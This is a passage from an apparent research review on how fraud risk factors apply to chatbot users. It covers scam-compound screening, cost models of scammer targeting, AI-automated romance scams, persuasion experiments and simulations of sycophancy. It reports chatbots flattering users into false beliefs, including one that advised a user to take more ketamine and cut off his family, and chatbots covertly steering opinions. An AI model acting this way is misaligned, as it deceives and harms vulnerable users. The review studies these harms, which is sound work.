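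The main result covers only players whose mood changed as intended, about 55% of those in the winning and losing games. The effect was weaker when Kircanski and colleagues included everybody. Leaving people out after random assignment also makes the comparison less reliable, since those who get worked up over a game may differ in other ways from those who don't, though the researchers found no such differences in the traits they measured. They recorded no real purchases. They also didn't ask whether the losing players felt angry or afraid, and earlier research found that anger makes people more willing to take risks while fear makes them less so. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about scams that work by frightening people.

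Excitement might make a user quicker to spend savings on a plan that a chatbot has praised, but Kircanski and colleagues' results give no reason to think that half an hour of it would also make the plan more convincing. Excitement that lasts for weeks might do so.

### Serious mental illness

Most of the research above leaves out people with serious mental illness. Kircanski and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a history of psychotic symptoms or bipolar disorder. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with hallucinations or delusions, and there are good reasons to think it raises the risk of being defrauded.

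Psychiatric Times' *Exploitation of Individuals With Psychosis* (2026) reports that schizophrenia often impairs attention, memory and planning, which makes it harder to notice inconsistencies in a story or resist pressure to act quickly. People with severe mental illness are also more likely to be poor, unemployed and isolated, so an offer of easy work or steady company may appeal to them more.

There is little direct evidence on whether mental illness makes people more vulnerable to fraud. The article cites research in which people with serious mental illness were up to four to six times as likely as the general population to become victims of crime. About one in five adults with a psychotic disorder were victims within a year. But these figures cover crime in general, including violence, so they don't show how often people with mental illness are defrauded.

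The article also describes two patients. "Monica", a 30-year-old with schizophrenia, felt delusional guilt about a boyfriend who had died. For years she had consulted an online medium, who asked her for money and supported her belief that she could hear spirits. When her family urged her to break off contact, she came to see them as controlling, and she was soon in hospital with acute psychosis. "Collin", 43, spent hours on fake cryptocurrency "jobs" and missed chances at real work. When the pay never came, he sometimes believed someone was deliberately blocking it and at other times believed he was already rich.

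These two cases show how a scam can feed an existing delusion, but they can't show how common this is, and doctors suspected that Monica also had an intellectual disability. Like a sycophantic chatbot, Monica's medium agreed with a belief she brought to the conversation, although the medium also wanted her money. To know whether chatbots have the same effect on people with psychosis, we have to look at the clinical evidence on chatbots.

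Depression is much more common than psychosis, and the evidence on it concerns fraud directly. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* summarises two analyses of the American Health and Retirement Study in which fraud victims were more depressed than other participants, although they were less educated in one analysis and more educated in the other. But both analyses draw on the same survey, and losing money can itself make people depressed.

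### Why victims are hard to pick out in advance

Self-control, conscientiousness and the other characteristics that StP-II measures are traits, meaning fairly stable differences between people. Excitement, agitation and exhaustion are states, which come and go within one person. Mental illness can involve both, since someone may have schizophrenia for life but be acutely psychotic for only a few weeks.

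A questionnaire filled in beforehand can measure traits, but not the state someone will be in when a scam arrives. Suppose a scam offer reaches 10,000 people, and one in ten is in a bad state at the time. If 10% of those people pay and 1% of the others do, there will be 190 victims, more than half of them in a bad state. People in that state are ten times as likely to pay, but if everyone is equally likely to be in it, an estimate based on the questionnaire can only give each person the same 1.9% risk.

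Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 have a trait that doubles their risk in either state. Of these, 76 would become victims, as would 152 of the other 8,000. Flagging everyone with the trait would raise 1,924 false alarms and miss two thirds of the victims.

Kircanski and colleagues' results don't show that real states have close to a tenfold effect, but other features of the situation seem to make a large difference. In the 2019 survey, people who met a scam on social media were far more likely to engage with it than the sample as a whole, and no trait in StP-II separates people nearly as well. Bad states also aren't evenly spread. A relative who knows that someone is having a psychotic episode or going through a divorce has information that a personality test doesn't provide.

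Emotional states may explain less about who is misled in long conversations than in short ones. If a person has a 10% chance of being in a bad state on any given day, independently of the day before, a scammer who phones once will probably not catch them in one. But someone who talks to the same scammer or chatbot every day for six weeks has a 99% chance of being in a bad state at least once. Since almost everyone would have had a bad day, stable differences could do more to explain why one person is misled and another isn't. These include how a person usually reacts on such days and whether they have anyone else to talk to.

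## How con artists choose targets and how automation changes the choice

Whether someone is still talking to a scammer after six weeks depends partly on the scammer. Long conversations take up workers' time, so scammers drop people who seem unlikely to pay. Victim records therefore reflect scammers' choices as well as victims' weaknesses, and those choices may change as automation reduces the labor each conversation takes.

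### How scam compounds screen people

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also mapped the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff did the early, text-based work of finding people and winning their trust. The other 13% were upper management, who took the money and handled laundering and technology. These shares may differ elsewhere.

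Workers often begin by pretending to have messaged a wrong number. When someone replies, the worker has to find out the person's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. A Malaysian whom traffickers had forced to work in Myawaddy said the team used these answers to decide whether to continue.

The teams look for money, which they infer from a person's job and lifestyle, and for signs that the person will be easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, quick replies and little scepticism. They drop people who have little money, rarely reply, keep raising doubts or don't warm to the worker.

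The interviews show what the compounds tell workers to look for, but not how well this selection works, because nobody followed the people the scammers dropped to see whether they would have paid.

### What screening does to a risk factor

Whether people lose money after engaging with a scammer depends partly on whether the scammer decides to carry on. Suppose 100 lonely people and 100 others reply to a romance-baiting text. The scammers keep talking to 80 of the lonely people and 20 of the others. A quarter of the people they keep talking to in each group eventually pay, which makes 20 lonely victims and 5 others. A researcher would find that lonely people were four times as likely to lose money after replying, even though they were no easier to persuade. If the scammers had carried on with everybody, there would have been 25 victims in each group.

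These figures are invented, and selection is unlikely to explain the whole link between loneliness and fraud. Scammers presumably look for lonely people because lonely people have paid more often in the past. In the Better Business Bureau data, lonely people replied more often to attractive offers but were no more likely to lose money to them. If scammers were dropping most people who weren't lonely, we would expect lonely people to lose money more often. But these offers included fake jobs, loans and grants, where a scammer can collect a fee quickly and has less need to screen. Higher earners lost money to these offers more often, as they would if scammers were looking for people with money.

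Scammers' screening of targets may especially distort the evidence on scepticism. Someone who voices doubts in the first week and never hears from the scammer again will probably remember having seen through the scam, and a survey will record that they engaged without losing money. But they only had to look like a poor prospect to be dropped, so we don't know whether their doubts would have survived another five weeks of affectionate messages.

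### Herley's model of the scammer's choice

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of targets as an investment decision. Some people are "viable", meaning that they will pay if the scammer pursues them. Everyone else wastes the scammer's time. If a scammer has N contacts, a share d of them is viable, each viable target brings a net gain of G, and each wasted pursuit costs C, then pursuing everyone earns:

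N[dG − (1 − d)C]

This is positive only if d is greater than C/(G + C). For example, if one person in 100 is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

In an invented example, a scammer has 1,000,000 contacts, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) are viable targets, and gains $2,000 from each viable target. The scammer can pursue everyone or use a filter that lets through half of the viable targets and 0.5% of the rest.

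| Cost of a wasted pursuit | Profit from pursuing everyone | Profit with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | −$18.0 million | $0.9 million |
| $2 | About zero | $1.0 million |
| $0.20 | $1.8 million | $1.0 million |

If each pursuit costs $20, the scammer can't make a profit without the filter. By using it, the scammer gives up 500 viable targets, worth $1 million, but avoids about 994,000 wasted pursuits. The filter is therefore no longer worth using once a wasted pursuit costs less than about $1.01.

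Herley uses the model to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria, a country that many people already associate with scams. On one website that collects these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but dealing with replies takes the scammer's time. An implausible story keeps most of the people who would later become suspicious from replying, so the scammer spends no time on them.

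The model also implies that scammers leave alone many people who would have paid. In Herley's example, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable, the scammer does best by pursuing about 82% of the viable people. If only 1% are viable, the scammer does best by pursuing just 34% of them, because finding the rest would require pursuing too many non-viable people. The other 66% would also have paid, but they would never appear in a study of victims.

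### What happens when conversation gets cheaper

A real scammer could loosen the filter gradually rather than keep it fixed or drop it entirely. In Herley's model, a target is worth pursuing if the chance that they are viable is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a viable target and C is the cost of a wasted pursuit. With a gain of $2,000, that threshold is one in 101 when a wasted pursuit costs $20, and one in 10,001 when it costs 20 cents. Many people who show few signs of loneliness or gullibility would meet the second threshold but not the first.

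Smaller sums also become profitable to pursue. If someone has only $200 to lose, a scammer who spends $20 on each failed attempt needs a better than one-in-11 chance of success to profit. If each failure costs 20 cents, the scammer needs only a better than one-in-1,001 chance. Having little money would then protect people much less from romance-baiting than it does now.

In the example above, the filter produces 500 victims and pursuing everyone produces 1,000. Half of the 1,000 are people whom scammers used to ignore, so a profile based on the original 500 wouldn't describe them. But the profile would still identify the people at greatest individual risk, since about 9% of those who pass the filter are viable, compared with 0.05% of everyone else. The new victims are numerous only because they come from a large group. Old victim profiles therefore understate the risk to people who don't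 seem vulnerable, but may still be right about who is most vulnerable.

The example assumes that only the cost of conversation changes. If every gang could pursue everyone, people would receive far more approaches and might become warier, and several gangs would compete for the same savings. Both effects would make pursuing everyone less profitable.

The final stage may also stay expensive, because Gressel and colleagues expect senior staff to keep handling it even if software does the earlier work. Gangs might then chat with almost anyone but pass only the richest and most trusting people to senior staff. If so, automation would change who spends weeks talking to a scammer more than it would change who loses very large sums.

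### How far scammers have automated their work

Gressel and colleagues found in interviews that cost was the main obstacle to full automation. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a language model. Some gangs were testing whether one worker could use a model to answer several targets at once, but this was much less common than using ChatGPT to translate or polish messages.

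Newer evidence suggests that the cost advantage of human labour is disappearing. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, ran romance scams in a simulated online environment and compared the cost with that of scam-centre workers. Leading commercial models resisted misuse, and very small models weren't capable enough to run the scam alone. But medium-sized open-source models could, and they cut costs by more than 90%. The insiders were talking about paid access to commercial models in 2024 and 2025, so they may well have been right at the time.

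In the invented example, a 90% cut would lower the cost from $20 to $2, and the filter would still be well worth using. The cost would have to fall by about 95% before pursuing everyone became more profitable. It may already be low enough for short scams. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) describes automated phone scammers and reports that one cryptocurrency theft took about two minutes and cost $0.12. The theft worked 40% of the time, but many failures across the paper's scams came from errors in transcribing speech, so the 40% figure partly measures whether the software could complete the task and isn't an estimate of how many people would fall for the call.

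Investigators have also found specialised software for scam compounds. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examines two sets of these tools. One program drafted automatic replies on 15 messaging and social media platforms, kept track of targets, and let scammers pass them to one another. Its sellers also advertised an analysis of how targets' emotions shifted during a conversation, and another product in the same suite screened phone numbers. Automation could therefore make screening better as well as less necessary. Much of this evidence comes from advertisements, a job posting and the software's code, so it is better evidence of what the tools could do than of how often scammers used each feature.

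*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), from the same investigation, describes the targets of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built on American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people at once and targeted about 50,000 in a month, according to records he smuggled out. His targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a security guard in Poland and a student in Indonesia, none of whom seems an obvious choice for a scammer seeking wealthy victims. But 50,000 a month is roughly 1,700 a day, so most of them probably received only a few messages. The records show how many people scammers can now approach, but scammers may still screen heavily after first contact.

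The most automated case is a network of fake dating apps described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A studio in China ran more than 20 versions of the app for American users, according to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026). Three in four profiles were AI personas, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, or about 94 per user, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026).

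The studio made money by selling credits that users needed to keep chatting. It could therefore profit from people without large savings, as we would expect from Herley's model when conversation takes little effort. It still distinguished among users, because its system flagged those who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic didn't publish the users' ages, sexes or losses, so we can't tell whether they resembled the victims of human-run romance scams.

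Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and other investigators have also treated heavy automation as unusual. OpenAI called the partly automated dating agency in Cambodia "unusual". Graphika, which analyses online networks, reports in *Fauxmantic Overtures* that it found little generative AI in romance scams in 2025 but has seen more since. Large scam operations now seem to use language models routinely, but scams that run with little human help remain the exception.

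If cheaper conversation is widening the pool of targets, victims should start to look less like the old profile. SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) cites figures from Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, that offer slight evidence of this. Reports of romance scams rose by 24% in the year to August 2026, but by 59% among customers aged 18 to 24. The larger rise may still represent few people if the starting figure was low, and scammers may just have moved to the apps young people use. Customers over 65 still accounted for 55% of the money lost.

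### When users select themselves

An ordinary chatbot doesn't select targets, so risk factors that appear in fraud studies because scammers look for them should matter much less for its users. Wealth is the clearest example. It makes a person worth pursuing, but there is no obvious reason it would make them more likely to believe a chatbot that praises their theory of physics.

Chatbot users and people who answer a Nigerian scam email both select themselves, but the scammer writes the email to put off sceptics. Chatbot companies have no reason to do this because they want as many users as possible, so their users should start out as a much more ordinary group than the people who reply to the scammer.

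That may change as conversations get longer. Users who find a chatbot's agreement empty or annoying can leave, while those who enjoy it have a reason to stay. After several weeks, the remaining users might resemble the people a scam compound would have kept, even though nobody screened them. A study of heavy users could then find them lonelier or less sceptical than average without showing whether the chatbot had made them so.

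Mild scepticism may protect people less from a chatbot than fraud studies would suggest, unless it also leads them to end the conversation. A scam worker who keeps hearing doubts will eventually give up on the target, but a chatbot will go on answering, so a user who doubts an idea on Monday can return to it every evening that week.

A chatbot instructed to persuade falls somewhere between these cases. The tenants' campaign with a housing-advice chatbot has little reason to drop unpromising users, because another conversation costs so little. But the campaign can choose where to advertise, and people with housing problems are more likely to use the chatbot. If many users were short of money, they may be more likely to need housing advice rather than easier to persuade. To find out which, researchers would have to assign people to the chatbot at random, including people who would never have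 sought it out.

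## What a chatbot adds to the con artist's methods

Once a scammer has decided that someone is worth the time, they still have to make that person believe the story and pay. Experiments partly support the idea that a chatbot would be better at this than any con artist because it is available at all hours and can discuss any subject. A chatbot's speed and its readiness to agree both have measurable effects, but personalisation and persistence have so far added less than one might expect.

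### How con artists persuade

In *The Psychology of Scams* (2009), written for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kath Evans treated falling for a scam as an error of judgement that the scammer provokes. Scammers claim the authority of a bank or government office, offer a prize that makes the fee look trivial, say that time is short, and ask for small steps before large ones. In Monica Whitty's 2013 model of the online dating scam, the scammer grooms the victim for a long time before asking for money.

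Romance-baiting uses nearly all of these methods. Workers in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues investigated follow scripts and learn how to give a target "emotional value". One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask much about the job and she would seem not to need their money. The worker, in character, brings up investing gradually, as a mentor might.

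The table compares these methods with what an ordinary chatbot does:

| Method | Romance-baiting | Ordinary chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed authority | A copy of a trading website, on sale for a little over $200 | Fluent, expert-sounding answers |
| Small commitments | A modest first investment | None planned, though the user may put in more and more time |
| Vivid rewards | Invented profits, some of which the target can really withdraw | Praise, and talk of what an idea could achieve |
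| Urgency | Pressure to invest more before the chance passes | No deadline of its own |
| Cutting off advisers | A move to a private app | No reason to do so, though it can happen |

An ordinary chatbot is not set up to take money from its user by a deadline. This removes much of the danger, but also some of the protection, because a scam has to end in a payment that a bank clerk or relative may notice. A false belief that develops in conversation with a chatbot may never involve a payment, and there is no scammer to end the conversation when the user's savings run out.

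A chatbot can also isolate someone without having a motive to do so. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A con artist might have given the same advice about his family to keep them from interfering, but the chatbot had nothing to gain from it.

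### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues came close to testing a chatbot as a con artist. The 32 people who enrolled in their experiment thought it was about how people form relationships online. They texted with a human and a program, each for at least 15 minutes a day, believing that both were people. After a week, the human and the program each asked participants to install an app.

The installation rates of 46% for the program's app and 18% for the human partner's amount to ten and four of the 22 people who finished. Participants also trusted the program more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the gap in how reliable the partners seemed could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Participants sent the program 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener" and another found the conversation "almost addictive".

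The human partners were a weak comparison. They worked at a university, had six hours of training and texted participants as part of their regular duties. As Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat. The program also recommended a productivity app, while the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may just have had more use for the productivity app.

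Ten of the 32 people dropped out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of time or interest rather than harm. But people who found chatting with strangers tedious were probably more likely to leave, so the results may describe people who enjoy such conversations.

With so few participants, one person's choice can change the conclusion. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the program's, a standard paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If one of those four turned down the program's app, it rises to about 0.07.

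The experiment is still decent evidence that a program can win people's affection over a week at least as well as briefly trained humans can. It can't show whether the program's constant attention or its warmth mattered more, since participants got both. The result applies much more to criminals' chatbots than to ordinary ones, because this program pretended to be human and had a request to make.

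### Fluent expertise

A con artist borrows authority from a logo or a job title, while a chatbot can produce detailed arguments on almost any subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such arguments work. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again.

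| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The average shift they produced rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance, and the AI's average was still 4.1 points higher.

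The AI's lead seems to come from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation also dropped from about 37 to about 12.

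Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation between 13 group averages, so it can't prove that extra claims change minds. But people were clearly bad at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

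*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceit. The distinction matters for judging whoever deploys the chatbot, but it protects users less, because they can hardly inspect 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes.

A criminal who uses a chatbot to pose as a lonely woman loses much of the advantage of its speed, because a 300-word message sent in under a second would reveal that she is a program. An openly labelled chatbot doesn't have to slow its replies to avoid detection.

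Knowing that the partner is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to the same kind of language model, but some participants thought their partner was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it. But the topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might argue harder about something they care about.

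The AI also persuaded people to give small amounts of money. In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to canvassers who had worked for the charity's former fundraising firm increased it by 6.6 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The opinion changes also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

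### Why an earlier review found no advantage

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, however, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

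Their search ended in May 2025, so the models are older, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of the twelve comparisons also used a single written message instead of a conversation, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. A model can't fit many claims into one short message. If AI's advantage comes from making many claims, we would expect it to do about as well as a human in such a test, as Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed-down AI did.

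Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, explains the gap similarly, by differences in AI model, format and topic. The meta-analysis gives this explanation only weak support. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested each factor alone. Conversation had a large advantage over single messages in a statistical model that combined all three, but that model estimated six quantities from twelve results. It also implied that GPT-3-era models were more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that it was fitting noise. The experiment with the slowed-down AI is better evidence, because the researchers deliberately changed the speed and length.

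### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged for people to receive the persuasive message. A chatbot in daily use depends on a suitable moment coming up, but it has many more conversations in which that can happen.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether this kind of patience works. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters about four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other users had an unaltered chatbot, and some also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

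Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. On that question, the open conversation gained 21 percentage points and the covert campaign gained 1, which could easily be chance (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

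One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This happened even though people were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and were later given news stories and suggested questions to steer them towards the economy.

But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people the argument never reached, the estimated effect only doubled, to 0.068. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Perhaps the mentions were too brief. They totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

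The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because people answered the questions straight after it. Among users whose chatbot had a chance to mention basic income in the 24 hours before they answered, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure but still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36.

Persistence therefore seems to achieve little when users would rather talk about something else, but it could achieve much more when they keep returning to the subject themselves. People use a housing-advice chatbot to talk about housing, so one instructed to argue for rent caps would constantly have chances to do so. The target of a romance scam wants to hear from the supposed lover, and a user with a new theory of physics may bring it up every night. Velez and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover such users.

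Users also rated the chatbot altered for covert persuasion as slightly more biased and were slightly less keen to keep using it. A chatbot that simply agrees with people is unlikely to put them off in this way.

### Personalisation and memory

Scam workers collect personal details about their targets, and a chatbot can store far more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested what a chatbot gains from such information. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received no information about the user, a second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

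Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did have some effect on what people disclosed and how they responded to advice. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330, so they could have missed smaller effects.

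They asked about trust and advice rather than persuasion, but they cite two earlier persuasion results that differ on how much tailoring a message helps. Hackenburg's group found in 2025 that tailoring political arguments to a person's demographics or starting opinion had a small effect compared with changing how developers trained or instructed the model. But Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than generic ones, including at raising the amount people were willing to pay or donate.

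We can't learn much about fraud from either result, because scammers use personal information differently. Adapting an argument to an outgoing personality changes it only slightly. A scammer who knows that a man's wife died in March and that he has $80,000 in savings can work out which story to use and how much to ask for. An experiment in which every participant discusses the same policy can't measure how much that knowledge helps.

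Memory may also matter in another way. Akbulut and colleagues describe a trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which access to past conversations made users more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool, although it didn't affect their social or emotional health. Memory also lets a user's idea carry over from one day to the next. Without it, the user has to explain the idea again to a chatbot that hasn't already praised it and might respond differently.

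### Constant agreement

Con artists flatter their targets, but they eventually have to ask for something the target may not want to give, which an ordinary chatbot never has to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, 11 leading models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which the community had decided that the user was in the wrong.

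Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disagreed. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

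In another of the experiments, participants read the same replies but were told that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the replies less when told they came from an AI, but the replies' agreement with them affected their judgement just as much. A warning label might therefore lower people's trust in a chatbot without making its flattery less effective.

The main weakness is the lack of a neutral group, since every chatbot or reply either approved or disapproved. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. The experiments also measured the effect of a single exchange, whereas the worrying cases involve weeks of agreement.

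Some evidence also suggests that support from a chatbot doesn't always harden opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed housing, immigration or economic policy with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their view. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of strengthening those beliefs. Perhaps people had already heard most of the arguments for their own side. Someone describing a private quarrel, or a theory they thought of last week, has heard from almost nobody else, so a chatbot's agreement could influence them much more.

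### How agreement can mislead a rational user

It would be natural to assume that only careless or gullible people could talk themselves into a false belief this way. Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest otherwise. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who revises their beliefs in exact proportion to the evidence as they understand it. In the paper's example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

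1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time, and otherwise says they are safe.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. If vaccines really are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing that way and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot picks a reply. An impartial reply reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
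4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% sure of a falsehood and doesn't know that the chatbot can be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened half the time when every reply was.

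A chatbot that invents evidence can obviously mislead people. More surprisingly, the problem persisted when the chatbot could report only true facts and chose the ones that suited the user. The paper's settings make it possible to work out why. Suppose that vaccines are safe and that the chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can back that up unless both facts favour vaccines, so the user hears an unfavourable fact 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If the user says they are safe, the user hears one only when both facts are unfavourable, which is 0.4² = 16% of the time. If q is how strongly the user believes that vaccines are dangerous, the overall chance of hearing an unfavourable fact is:

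0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This passes 50% when q reaches about 71%. Above that point, the replies tend to push the user further from the truth instead of back towards it. Each unfavourable fact multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, so three in a row at the start, which happens in about 9% of conversations, would take the user from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 77%. Some of these users will recover, but from then on the chatbot's selection of facts works against them.

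Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. This user was misled much less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, the user was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and the user discounted it. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up, so a truthful sycophant was more dangerous to the informed user.

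The result for informed users is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. Probability theory implies that a correctly informed Bayesian who starts at 50% can become 99% sure of something false no more than one time in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Most of the danger in the simulations therefore falls on users who think the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real people may also do worse than the simulated user. Chat transcripts show that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy, but his beliefs kept escalating.

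The simulations can't be used to estimate how many real users are at risk, because Chandra and colleagues chose plausible settings rather than fitting them to data. The simulated user also has no source of information other than the chatbot. A friend who passed on facts regardless of the user's opinion would pull the user back towards the truth. This fits the fraud evidence that people who discussed a particular offer with someone were less likely to lose money.

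In the simulations, all the users facing a given chatbot are identical. They start with the same belief and reason equally well, but some end up certain of the truth and others certain of a falsehood. The difference comes from luck in the first few replies, which a questionnaire given beforehand couldn't detect. Real users do differ, so risk factors can still help predict who will be misled, but even a perfect list of them would miss some victims.

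### The comparison with a psychic

In his 2023 essay *The LLMentalist Effect*, the software writer Baldur Bjarnason compared chatbots to psychics who use cold reading. A cold reader makes statements that would fit almost anyone, such as that the client has suffered a loss, and lets the client supply the details. The client remembers the statements that fitted and credits the psychic with insight. Bjarnason argued that chatbots seem intelligent for similar reasons. They attract people who are already keen on them, these people read meaning into plausible replies, and training on human ratings rewards replies that sound right to people.

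The comparison works best when a user is looking for personal or spiritual meaning. A chatbot that tells a user they have always sensed something others missed does much the same as the medium who supported "Monica" in her belief that she could hear spirits.

Cold reading doesn't explain in general how chatbots mislead people. It depends on vagueness, because a specific statement could turn out to be wrong. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study made dozens of specific, checkable claims in each conversation, and the groups that heard more claims changed their minds more. It also moved people away from opinions they already held, which a psychic who only reflects the client's own beliefs couldn't do.

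A user can also be misled without overrating the chatbot's intelligence. Bjarnason was mainly explaining why people think a chatbot understands them. But a highly capable chatbot can give someone accurate facts and still leave them with a false belief, as the truthful sycophant did with the simulated user. Learning how cold reading works would help that user very little, because the facts would be specific and true, and the user wouldn't see the ones the chatbot left out.

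## Testing fraud predictors in chatbot persuasion experiments

The most direct test of whether fraud risk factors apply to chatbot users is to measure people's traits and then have a chatbot try to persuade them. Like a simulated scam, such an experiment gives everyone the same exposure.

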